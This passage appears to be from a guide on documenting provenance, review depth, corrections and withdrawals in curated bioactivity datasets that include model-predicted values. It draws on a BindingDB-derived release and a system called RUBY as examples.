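| Model | exact model version, prompt version, date |
| Automatic checks | passage found, InChIKey matched, no comparable database entry |
| Human review | none |
| Status | active |

A dataset should record where each value came from, distinguishing at least reported measurements, copies from other databases, calculations from other fields and model predictions. Users can then exclude predictions with one filter. The dataset should also record the version of any model used and its prompt, so that if a later audit finds a fault in either, the team can retrieve every row it produced.

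The review field should record how thorough the check was. Of the data points that passed *RUBY*'s review of source documents, 68% were checked against only the abstract or supplement. A single label such as "verified" would have hidden this, so the released rows show whether a review was partial or full and whether it checked the document or the compound itself.

The release as a whole also needs documentation. *A curated multi-endpoint drug-protein bioactivity dataset with construct-aware protein targets* (2026) is a good example. It starts from BindingDB's export of 1 July 2026, which has 3,228,554 rows, and numbers each row before any processing. The release includes a list of excluded records, validation summaries, an explanation of every column and a file manifest. The exclusion list lets a user tell whether a missing compound was absent from BindingDB or removed during processing.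 A team that uses models should add its audit results, including the sample size for each stratum and the number of errors found.

Mistakes will remain, so users need an address for reporting them and the team needs a way to correct them. Because few people report errors, the team should grade a new random sample for each release and whenever it changes the model or the prompt. A correction should keep the record number, the old value, the reason and the date. If no correct replacement is available yet, the record should be inactive. For example, *RUBY* assigned the 885 records with the wrong protein to the right target but withheld them from training until the new protein input was ready.

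A withdrawn record should keep its number too, with its status changed to "withdrawn". If the row disappears, a database that copied it may keep the false value indefinitely. If every release includes a machine-readable list of corrected and withdrawn record numbers, the maintainers of ChEMBL, PubChem or a company's own database can find their copies and update them at the next import.
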